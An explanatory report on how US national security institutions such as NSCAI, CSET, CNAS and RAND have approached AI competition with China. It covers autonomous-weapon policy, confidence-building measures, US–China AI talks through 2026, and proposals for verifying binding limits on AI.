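# US National Security Think Tanks on AI: Competition with China and Arms Control

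## What did the 2021 AI commission say about China and limits on AI weapons?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and both are building it into their armed forces. Since 2021, four American institutions have shaped much of Washington's thinking about this rivalry, including whether the two governments could agree to limit any of it.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary public body, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 to advise lawmakers and the president. The commission delivered its final report on March 1, 2021. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research center at Georgetown University whose analysts write for US policymakers about the security side of new technologies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank on defense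 and foreign policy whose audience includes the Pentagon and Congress. It takes no institutional positions (CNAS, 2025), so the views in a CNAS paper are only its authors' own. RAND, the oldest and largest of the four, is a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work under contract to the US government, including the armed services.

Analysts at these institutions mostly fall somewhere between two positions. *Managed competition* holds that the United States should keep or widen its AI lead over China while using talks and rules to prevent accidents and war. *Cooperative restraint* holds that both countries should agree to limit or slow some of their own AI development or use. *Arms control* covers agreements, formal or tacit, that restrain the development, production, fielding or use of particular weapons or capabilities. A *confidence-building measure* (CBM) lowers the risk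 of unintended war without capping either side's capabilities, such as advance notice of a test or a rule about how close one side's drones may come to the other's ships.

### The commissioners and their ties to the think tanks

The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce picked the commissioners. Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The rest were technologists, executives, academics and national security professionals. The commissioners reached consensus on the final report, according to NSCAI's *Preface*.

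Several people connect the commission to the think tanks. Work had been chief executive of CNAS before he went to the Pentagon in 2014. Jason Matheny, whom Congress appointed to the commission, was CSET's founding director. He later led White House policy on technology and national security and became president of RAND in July 2022, according to a biography from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2023). Paul Scharre of CNAS and Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania consulted for the commission. Scharre disclosed this at a panel four days after the report came out, according to CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). Horowitz said at the panel that neither of them was fully unbiased, but that the commission "wrote whatever they wanted" after listening to them.

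This overlap makes praise from CNAS weak evidence that the report was good. Megan Lamberth and Martijn Rasser of CNAS welcomed the report as a concrete and comprehensive plan in *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence*, published in Defense One. One of their colleagues had advised on the report, and the commission's vice chair had once run CNAS.

### Staying ahead of China

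Most of the report is about winning the AI competition with China. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and they took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They wrote, "We must win the AI competition," and also described it as a contest of values, pointing to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression.

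The commission wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defines an AI-ready military as one whose troops have basic digital literacy and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The department was to set performance goals and define a common network for all the services by the end of 2021. Much of this is infrastructure and training, which a military could complete without fielding any autonomous weapons. But the commission also pressed for speed, telling senior officials to "accept higher uncertainty and risk" in pursuing new technologies.

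Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion for federal AI research and development, which they called a modest down payment. The figure matches the sum of two annual targets, at least $8 billion for defense (reported by Lamberth and Rasser) and $32 billion for non-defense research by 2026, to be reached by doubling spending each year (Peterson 2021). Federal spending fell far short. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts non-defense spending at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, when the commission's schedule called for $16 billion. The money came from companies instead, with private investment in American AI passing $109 billion in 2024.

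NSCAI's *The Final Report* set a goal of staying "at least two generations ahead" of potential adversaries in chips, where a generation is one step toward smaller and denser circuits. Schmidt and Work suggested spending perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking, because a single plant across 110 miles of water from China made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. In remarks that WestExec reproduced, Work said that if China absorbed Taiwan, the United States might go from two generations ahead to two behind.

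China's gap in chipmaking lasted for some years. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, about five years behind the world leader, Taiwan's TSMC. Because the leader was Taiwanese, China's lag did not resolve Work's concern about dependence on Taiwan.

Michael Klare, who writes on arms control, read the commission's recommendations as a call for an arms race. In The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, he compared its warnings to the missile and bomber "gaps" of the Cold War. He predicted that universities would become outposts of the Defense Department and that scrutiny of Chinese scholars would turn into discrimination. He also asked Congress to check the premise that AI will decide future battles before funding the commission's plans. The commission's own language gives good support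 to his reading, since telling a government to "organize to win" is asking it to race. His forecast of a government-funded mobilization has been less accurate, at least for the civilian research budget.

While the commission was still drafting, it had received a milder warning from three research and advocacy groups: the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI). In their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), they accepted that the United States should try to keep its edge but objected to treating great-power rivalry as the whole problem. They argued that pursuing advantage single-mindedly could push unsafe systems into service and raise the odds of a "flash war," in which automated systems on both sides escalate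 faster than people can intervene. They asked for talks with rivals as well as allies, Pentagon incentives that put safety ahead of speed, and a State Department study of international rules on autonomous weapons, including a possible ban.

### Four judgments on autonomous weapons

The commission took up those dangers mainly in the fourth of its sixteen chapters, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without human intervention. The commission first judged that militaries can use such weapons lawfully if engineers design and test them properly and a human commander or operator authorizes their use. It added that better target recognition might spare civilians, citing a study of Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualty incidents that US forces caused. In the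 commission's view, once a person has authorized a strike on a target or group of targets, the machine can complete the later steps alone. A weapon loitering over a city would need new authorization more often than one under water or in space.

Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* sets out the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which saw that arrangement as the problem. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not pick a specific target, and so does not know exactly where or when it will strike or whom it will kill. Machine learning makes this worse, because even the developers may be unable to predict what the system will do. The commission proposed testing, but that was a weak answer in 2021. Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, told the CNAS panel that it was "really not clear" how anyone would test a learning system for such settings.

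Her doubt also applies to the second judgment, that existing Defense Department procedures can ensure that US systems are safe and lawful. The main procedure is Directive 3000.09, a 2012 policy that requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before it enters service. Toner pointed out that the judgment means the department would stop a system that failed its checks, and that some readers had wrongly read it as an announcement that such weapons were coming.

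Third, NSCAI found little evidence that competitors of the United States had equally rigorous procedures. Russia had sent poorly performing robotic vehicles into combat in Syria. The Chinese company Ziyan advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes, and China was exporting such systems. Neither government had published anything like the American directive, but this is weaker evidence than the other points because a secret procedure may be strict or lax.

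Fourth, the commission refused to support a global ban on these weapons. States had been discussing them at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, and the commission doubted that any clear definition would leave existing US capabilities alone. No one could verify compliance either, because inspectors would need short-notice access to the code inside the weapons, which no military was likely to grant. The commission also expected Russian and Chinese commitments to be "empty ones," so a treaty would pressure only law-abiding countries. It thought a treaty would also make it harder for allied forces to fight together if some allies signed and the United States did not.

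Klare's account in The Nation mentions only the distrust of Russia and China. But the verification problem matters more to the argument, because inspectors who could see inside the weapons could also tell if a country wasn't keeping its promise. The commission acknowledged this by leaving room for future limits on specific types of technology "when such an agreement could be verifiable." Some of its reluctance would probably remain even with better inspection, because it also thought the weapons were useful.

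### A nuclear pledge that nobody could check

The first of the chapter's five recommendations was that the United States state publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. This would require little of Washington, since US policy already required the president's explicit authorization. NSCAI admitted that no one could verify Russian or Chinese pledges, but argued that the pledges could be stabilizing anyway, as a response to "a classic prisoner's dilemma." By this logic, a country has less reason to hand launch decisions to a machine when it is confident that its rivals have not done so.

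The label does not quite fit, and the difference affects whether an unenforceable promise can help. Suppose a country scores 3 points when both sides keep humans in charge, 1 when both automate, and 0 when it alone holds back. If automating alone scores 4, automating is the better choice whatever the rival does (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0). This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and an unenforceable promise changes nothing. If automating alone scores 2, the best reply to restraint is restraint (3 beats 2), although the best reply to automation is still automation. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A promise can help here because each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

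The commission's argument depends on the second set of numbers. They are plausible for nuclear launch, where a system that might fire by mistake also endangers its owner. They are much less plausible for a drone that reacts faster than the enemy's, where a country may gain an advantage by acting alone. This distinction is the best defense of the commissioners' willingness to seek a Chinese promise on nuclear launch while dismissing one on autonomous weapons, though they did not draw it themselves.

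They acknowledged that some leaders may trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order, and that a foreign pledge would not remove this reason to automate. Russia had reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system that automated launch authorization. In Track II dialogues, which are non-binding talks between unofficial experts, Chinese participants had been hesitant to say that Beijing would pledge to keep humans in control. In November 2024, however, the two countries' presidents did affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

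At the CNAS panel, Horowitz defended unverified pledges by citing the Biological Weapons Convention. It has no verification regime, which he thought had perhaps made violations more likely, but it still helped create a strong norm. Scharre did not see how rivals would agree on anything harder if they would not sign even the non-binding nuclear pledge.

### Talks, tripwires and research on inspection

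The commission also recommended setting common standards with allies for developing, testing and using AI weapons, and having American diplomats warn those allies about the military disadvantages of joining a ban. It proposed research on features that stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming a weapon. The United States might share these features with Russia and China, as it once shared with the Soviet Union the locks that prevent unauthorized arming of nuclear weapons.

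The commission rejected a ban because it considered arms control of AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable," and it wrote that binding limits would probably have to wait until that changed. It also recommended that the Defense and Energy departments work on verification. One idea was for weapons to keep tamper-evident records of their operation, which international inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a violation. Horowitz was doubtful about formal arms control for a technology this general, saying "it's not like we had arms control for electricity."

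The commission expected more from talks. It proposed adding AI to the existing US–Russia Strategic Security Dialogue and starting a similar dialogue with China, which had resisted one for nearly a decade but had lately shown interest. The talks might produce an agreement on how autonomous systems should behave when they encounter each other, modeled on the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The commission credited that idea to a CNAS paper that Horowitz and Scharre had published two months earlier. The three countries might also build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, which would block escalation in certain situations until a human intervened.

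Arms control specialists had asked for much of this. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, describes a meeting on November 24, 2020, at which experts convened by the Arms Control Association urged the commission's representatives to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, install tripwires, and raise the risks with Moscow and Beijing. He reports that all of their recommendations entered the final report "in one form or another." The association published that claim on its own website, but the chapter supports it, although the commission narrowed one recommendation. The experts wanted human control over all decisions involving nuclear weapons, while the commission required it only for authorizing their use and, in a footnote, favored AI assistance with early warning and launch detection.

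The author who accused the commission of starting a race also reported, the same month, that it had taken the arms controllers' advice. Both accounts are accurate, because the advice was about keeping a crisis from getting out of control, and the commission could accept it without giving up any AI weapon it wanted the United States to have.

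## What confidence-building measures have been proposed, and which have been tried?

Two months before the commission reported, its consultants Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out their own ideas in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They thought talk of an AI "arms race" was overblown, because military spending on AI was still modest and armed forces were adopting AI much as they had adopted computers. They worried more about a "race to the bottom" on safety.

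Suppose a military has a new AI system that needs another year of testing. If its leaders believe a rival is about to field something similar, they may field theirs early. The rival's leaders then have the same reason to hurry. Both countries end up with less reliable weapons than they wanted, even if neither has spent more money and even if the original fear was mistaken.

Horowitz and Scharre's historical examples come from wartime. Competition may have sped up the introduction of poison gas in the First World War, and in the Second, Germany invested in jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters that matured only after the war. For peacetime, they had to use commercial examples, self-driving cars and airliner automation, where competitive pressure seems to have made accidents more likely. They also acknowledged that armed forces have a reason to test weapons properly, because they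 want them to work.

Unreliable systems are especially dangerous in a standoff. The autonomous systems of 2021 could only follow their programming, so they could not interpret an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" as sailors can. Today's AI models can interpret such an order, which weakens this part of the argument. But there is still no way to recall an autonomous boat that has lost radio contact, and if it fires, the other side cannot tell whether a national leader intended it to.

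### Proposals and their drawbacks

Horowitz and Scharre offered their measures as ideas for discussion and gave a drawback for nearly every one.

One idea was for the two militaries to talk directly. Before sending an autonomous vehicle into contested waters, one side could privately tell the other what to expect and answer questions. These talks would help most when distrust is high, but that is also when they are hardest to arrange. Unofficial "Track II" dialogues are easier to keep going because they don't commit any government, but this also limits what they can achieve. One between the Brookings Institution and China's Tsinghua University has continued through periods of high tension, which Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes to mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

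Countries could also publish how they test military AI, agree on common testing standards and share civilian research on safety. These measures directly address the race to the bottom, since a military has less reason to cut its tests if it thinks its rival is completing its own. But no one could verify that a country was following the standards, and if the standards worked, they would make an adversary's weapons more reliable. Horowitz and Scharre left open whether a rival's effective weapons are worse than its faulty ones. The answer probably depends on the situation. Faulty weapons are the bigger danger to both countries on a peacetime patrol, when neither wants a fight, but American commanders would much rather face them than effective ones in a war over Taiwan.

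Paint, lights or radio signals could show how autonomous a vehicle is. Pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show the missiles underneath, but a light, unlike a visible missile, can be misleading. Foreign crews could also misread honest markings, since operators have sometimes caused accidents by misunderstanding the automation in their own systems, and a foreign crew would know much less about it. Horowitz and Scharre warned that a signal people trust but misread could be more dangerous than no signal.

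They also suggested keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas. This would help most in areas that two countries both claim, but a government that agrees to stay out may seem to be giving up its claim.

For nuclear weapons, Horowitz and Scharre proposed the same human control over launch that the commission later recommended, and added that no country should put nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers or submarines. Under these rules, a country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike would have to give up automatic retaliation, which they conceded might make it quicker to launch in a crisis.

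Their most developed proposal was an "international autonomous incidents agreement," which the commission borrowed. It was modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricted dangerous maneuvers and harassment, gave crews ways to signal what they were doing, and set up regular consultations, but did not limit how many ships either country could have. A version for autonomous systems could add notice of deployments in disputed areas and a hotline for incidents. However, countries abandon rules when the advantage of breaking them is large enough. Older laws of naval warfare required submarines to surface before attacking merchant ships, which left them exposed, and this led to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.

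### A drone boat meets a warship

An agreement like this has a large advantage over a limit on software because the other side can see whether a vehicle is following it. For example, the United States and China might agree that drone boats must stay at least 500 yards from warships (an invented figure), follow the normal rules about which vessel gives way, and broadcast their position. If a Chinese destroyer then approached an uncrewed American patrol boat in the South China Sea, the destroyer's crew could check all three. Radar would show the boat's distance and course, and a false broadcast would not match the radar track. If the boat came within 300 yards, the crew would have a record to take to the next meeting between the two navies.

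An agreement might bar an uncrewed boat from firing without a person's approval, but a destroyer's crew watching the boat could not tell whether it was complying. Whether it fired or held its fire, it would look the same under a person's control as under a program's. Even if a navy let inspectors read the software, an update could change it the next day.

But rules about visible behavior mostly cover calm encounters. The boat could keep its distance for years without anyone learning what it would do if a ship rammed it.

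In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Tom Shugart, a CNAS fellow who studies maritime conflict, considered what rivals in the Indo-Pacific could verify about each other's uncrewed vehicles. He thought a rival could check a vehicle's position, movement, markings, broadcasts and sometimes its weapons, but could not readily check whether it was autonomous or remotely controlled, how it would respond to an attack, or whether it carried nuclear weapons. This is a weakness in the marking proposal, because a foreign crew can see that a light is on but cannot tell whether it is accurate. It would also be hard to verify compliance with one of Shugart's own recommendations, a promise by both countries to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles.

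Shugart wanted to build on existing rules. The United States would first announce its own rules for uncrewed systems alongside allies such as Japan and Australia. It would then negotiate small additions to its maritime agreements with China, and finally seek broader ones, including shared radio frequencies and a promise not to blind each other's navigation sensors. Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear promise at any time, which makes the package easier to sign but also easier to drop. Shugart expected that one or both countries might drop it in a serious crisis, because destroying a drone is a way to show resolve without killing anyone.

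He preferred these measures to a ban because he thought the large-scale use of autonomous weapons at sea and in the air was probably inevitable. Some missiles already choose among targets, and a remotely piloted drone can look exactly like an autonomous one.

### Measures for AI companies

Rules for ships and aircraft do not cover the AI models that companies build and that governments increasingly use for analysis and planning. In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on these models, and researchers from CSET and CNAS were among the co-authors of its proceedings. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, listed six measures that companies or governments could adopt:

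- crisis hotlines
- sharing information about incidents
- publishing "system cards," which describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results
- labels or watermarks that identify AI-generated content
- joint exercises, including "red teaming," in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- sharing datasets and tests

The participants could not agree on what counts as an incident. The term might cover the discovery that a model can help design a biological weapon, or only large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. They also noted that outsiders would struggle to check a system card, because it often describes an early, unreleased version of a model. A country's rivals might exaggerate or understate what their models can do.

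Shoker and colleagues were more hopeful than Horowitz and Scharre about sharing safety research. They pointed out that a company can train a chatbot to refuse questions about bomb-making without making it more capable, so the company can share the method without revealing much. The argument is weaker for weapons, because hitting the right target is a matter of both safety and performance.

### What the two governments have done

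In February 2023 the US State Department issued its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It lists non-binding good practices, such as careful testing and the ability to switch a system off, and other governments may endorse it. China did not do so in 2023.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California that November. Despite rumors of an agreement on AI, they promised only a working group, and five months later there had been little progress in defining it, according to CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024).

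US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the meeting committed neither country to anything. According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the talks stalled partly because the White House and the State Department sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted toward politics and trade. The two sides also seem to have wanted different things. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Washington as wanting a specialized channel for managing risk, and Beijing as treating the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks.

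In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement, and that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. They say the governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but not whether to follow it. This fits Horowitz and Scharre's expectation that countries would sign such a pledge only if it matched what they already did, so the statement probably changed little about how either country handles its nuclear weapons.

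After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. The former US diplomat Jay Kimmel noted in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that details were still scant as the next summit approached.

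The first AI dialogue under the new arrangement took place in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's Commerce Ministry. The setting was odd, since trade had helped to derail the Geneva meeting. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he and Trump agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. They agreed to hold the next round of the dialogue in November. *Urgent* (2026), a brief announcement from China's state news agency Xinhua, does not define an incident or name the offices that would report one. In early November Bessent said that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

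Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He described the agreement in two ways, saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

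The first of these promises might rule out a drone boat that chooses its own targets, while the second would allow it as long as a person had ordered the operation, a condition the 2021 commission already expected American forces to meet. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, so there is no text to show which version the leaders accepted. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's term for AI.) China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of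 military AI*.

So far the US and Chinese governments have tried the least demanding measures. They have held talks, issued statements of principle and promised a channel for incidents, but they have not announced any rules for how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other.

### The record at sea

The United States and China already have agreements of this kind for crewed ships and aircraft. The 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement set up regular safety talks, and a 2014 memorandum added rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that dangerous incidents continued after both. Shugart reports that Chinese warships repeatedly risked collisions with American ships, which the 2014 memorandum should have prevented.

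Continued incidents do not prove that an agreement failed, because there might have been more without it. Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s, more than a decade after the 1972 agreement, yet Shugart credits that agreement with making collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe. He gives no similar evidence of improvement for the US–China agreements. One likely reason is that such rules prevent misunderstandings but not deliberate maneuvers, such as cutting across another ship's path. Rules can still limit the harm when countries clash. Indian and Chinese troops fought on their disputed border in 2020 despite several agreements, but they mostly used fists and clubs because the agreements discouraged firearms.

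The record on crisis communication is worse. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China canceled several military dialogues, leaving the defense hotline effectively unusable, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, China's military refused a hotline call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Shugart's explanation is that Beijing treats these links as a reward for friendlier American behavior, whereas Washington wants them most when relations are bad. If he is right, the new channel for AI incidents could become unusable in the same way.

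In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren draw a more hopeful lesson from the same history. They argue that the two countries can keep talks going when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. They propose a standing dialogue modeled on the 1998 agreement, with a coordinating group and smaller groups that include technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists. Participants would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterward. Existing defense channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

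They claim only that talks can last, not that talks stop incidents. The 1998 agreement supports this only in part, because China canceled its meetings, among others, in 2022, although they resumed in 2024. But most of what Godek and Elmgren propose does not depend on either government responding during a crisis. Officials can agree on definitions beforehand and review an incident weeks later, when tensions have eased. Only notification has to work on the day of an incident, and that is the part the two governments announced in September.

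## Could the United States and China hold each other to binding limits on AI?

The measures Washington and Beijing have tried so far leave both free to build any AI they like. A binding limit is harder because each country has to give something up and check whether the other has done the same.

### Why some weapons bans last

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, asked why some limits on weapons have held and others have collapsed. They compared cases ranging from the medieval popes' ban on crossbows, which armies ignored, to modern treaties, and concluded that a limit has to be both desirable and feasible to hold.

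A limit is desirable when a weapon's "perceived horribleness" outweighs its military value. A weapon may seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, cannot be used without harming civilians, or threatens political stability. Whether a limit is feasible depends on whether the line between allowed and forbidden is clear, whether armed forces can keep to it in practice, whether countries can check each other's compliance, and how many countries must agree.

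The ban on lasers that permanently blind people does well on both counts. The rule is simple, and armies lose little by complying because they may still use "dazzlers" that blind an enemy temporarily. The submarine rules that broke down in the First World War were much less feasible, because they allowed submarines but limited their use in ways that crews could not follow safely.

A weapon's horror is not enough to get it banned. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but the countries that have them find them too useful to give up. Gas has some military value too, since soldiers fight badly in masks, yet most countries have refrained from using it, partly for fear that the enemy would respond in kind. Scharre and Lamberth found that this fear matters much more than whether an agreement is legally binding. They drew their criteria from the same history they use the criteria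 to explain, so the good fit between the two is only weak evidence that the criteria are right.

Scharre and Lamberth thought a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible. Armed forces use AI to predict when engines will need repair and to sort images, and civilians use the same methods, so negotiators could not draw a clear line between military and civilian AI. They compared a "no AI" rule to a promise in the late nineteenth century not to industrialize. But governments of that era agreed to limit particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets, and limits on particular military uses of AI might work in the same way.

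A narrow limit is hard to word well while a technology is still changing. In 1899 governments banned projectiles filled with poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. A weapon's software is also hard to see, so negotiators could ban something visible instead. The United States and China could give up all small armed drones, autonomous or not, much as Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missiles, not just nuclear-armed ones. This would be easier to check but less desirable, because both countries would also lose the remotely piloted ones.

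### Inspecting the part that fires

Inspectors can verify a limit on software alone only by looking inside the weapon. The 2021 commission doubted that any military would allow this, but a month before the commission's report, CSET had published a proposal for narrower inspections. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021) argued that because a drone is a collection of subsystems, inspectors mainly need to see the one that releases weapons.

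Suppose a treaty requires a human decision before a drone fires. An inspection would have four steps:

1. The two countries agree on which subsystem releases weapons and open its code and hardware to inspectors. Everything else, including the operating system, can stay closed, and inspectors assume that the closed parts contain AI.
2. Inspectors check that the open subsystem contains no AI of its own.
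3. They trace where its commands come from. If an order to fire could come from a closed part, the drone fails. If such orders can come only through an open channel that leads back to a person, it passes.
4. They run the approved code through a cryptographic hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. Even a small change to the code produces a very different string, and no one can practically work backward from the string to the code. At the next visit, inspectors hash the code again and compare the two strings.

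Designers can make the third step easier by placing a "checkpoint," a small filtering program, in front of the weapons. It might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but block an order to fire from the same source. A drone like this would pass inspection even if its software chose the target and a person approved the strike in two seconds, so the inspection cannot establish that human control is meaningful.

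Mittelsteadt acknowledged that engineers would have to redesign many weapons to separate their parts, that checkpoints could slow the weapons down, and that greater openness would create cybersecurity risks. The hash also reveals a change only when someone computes it, so a country could restore the approved version just before each inspection. Mittelsteadt suggested fitting weapons with a device that would hash the code regularly and broadcast the result, but a military would have good reason to remove the transmitter in a war. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth still considered inspections a weak solution unless someone could solve the problem of quick software updates.

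Mittelsteadt borrowed a standard from Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, under which verification can be imperfect as long as it detects any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Autonomous drones are hard to verify even by this standard, because a country could update a whole fleet much faster than it could build new missiles.

### Checking data centers

Large data centers take longer to build and are harder to hide than software updates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, considers rules for AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. One such rule might require a country to test new models before releasing them widely, to see whether they would help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

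Inspectors would need to establish that a country trained and used its declared models as it claims, that those models meet the rules, that its known data centers did no other large-scale work, and that it has no hidden data centers. To check for undeclared work, they could use power meters to estimate how much computing the chips did. They could then rerun samples of the declared work on a separate set of chips that both countries trust. If the declared work accounted for only 70 percent of the computing, for example, the country would have to explain the rest.

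Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A country that wanted to cheat would have to get past all of them. But the chip features and monitoring devices are not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect countries could evade them until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews could begin sooner. Their effectiveness would depend on how many people knew about a violation, how loyal those people were, and whether anyone could protect them from their own government.

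Engineers have since started work on some of the missing verification tools. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a data center's network traffic for later checking, although the design is still an outline and does not address hidden data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines whether tracking chips and inspecting sites is technically feasible, but not whether governments would accept the intrusion.

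The United States and China would have some precedent for accepting outside monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors weighed and scanned vehicles leaving former missile plants but could not enter the plants. Monitors outside a data center could similarly measure its power use, heat and network traffic.

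These methods would do little to verify a limit on drones. Baker and colleagues point out that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes, so a country could follow every rule on large data centers and still train targeting software elsewhere.

### The "dead zone"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about inspections. In their essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned, they argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look alike, so inspectors need deep access to tell them apart. But AI is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so deep access would expose far more than the inspectors need to know. Nuclear inspections are easier to accept because a visit to a power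 plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces.

Baker and colleagues hope to avoid this problem with devices that confirm compliance without revealing a country's models or data. If engineers can build such devices, the "dead zone" argument will be much weaker for the largest AI models. It will remain strong for weapons software, which needs less computing and reveals more about how a military fights.

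Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel". Leading states and companies would use digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, and would withhold advanced military AI from countries that refused to do the same. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join to keep government customers and access to markets. The American chemical industry had a similar reason to take part in the Chemical Weapons Convention, since exclusion could have cost it $600 million a year.

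But a watermark identifies only the systems that carry it. To find military AI that a member had left unmarked, the cartel would need audits and monitoring of development sites, as Vaynman and Volpe propose. These measures would bring back much of the intrusion that made ordinary arms control unattractive.

They also concede that the plan works only if cheating brings a small and brief advantage. It would fail if one country could gain a decisive lead by being first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks.

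### When is it rational to hold back?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models two countries that each decide whether to develop AGI cautiously or to race, putting speed ahead of safety. Exactly one country develops AGI first. It receives a payoff of A and the other country receives B, so the first-mover advantage is A − B.

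If both countries race or both are cautious, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the cautious country wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country races, both suffer a harm c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of AGI, its use to create new weapons, or a war between great powers.

Against a cautious rival, racing brings a country an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. If the gain exceeds c, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c exceeds the gain, mutual caution is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its choice alone. This second case has the same structure as the assurance game that could make a nuclear pledge useful.

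Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The threshold is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows the expected payoffs for one cost below the threshold and one above it.

| | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| Both race | 50 each | 35 each |
| A lone racer | 66 | 51 |
| The lone racer's cautious rival | 34 | 19 |

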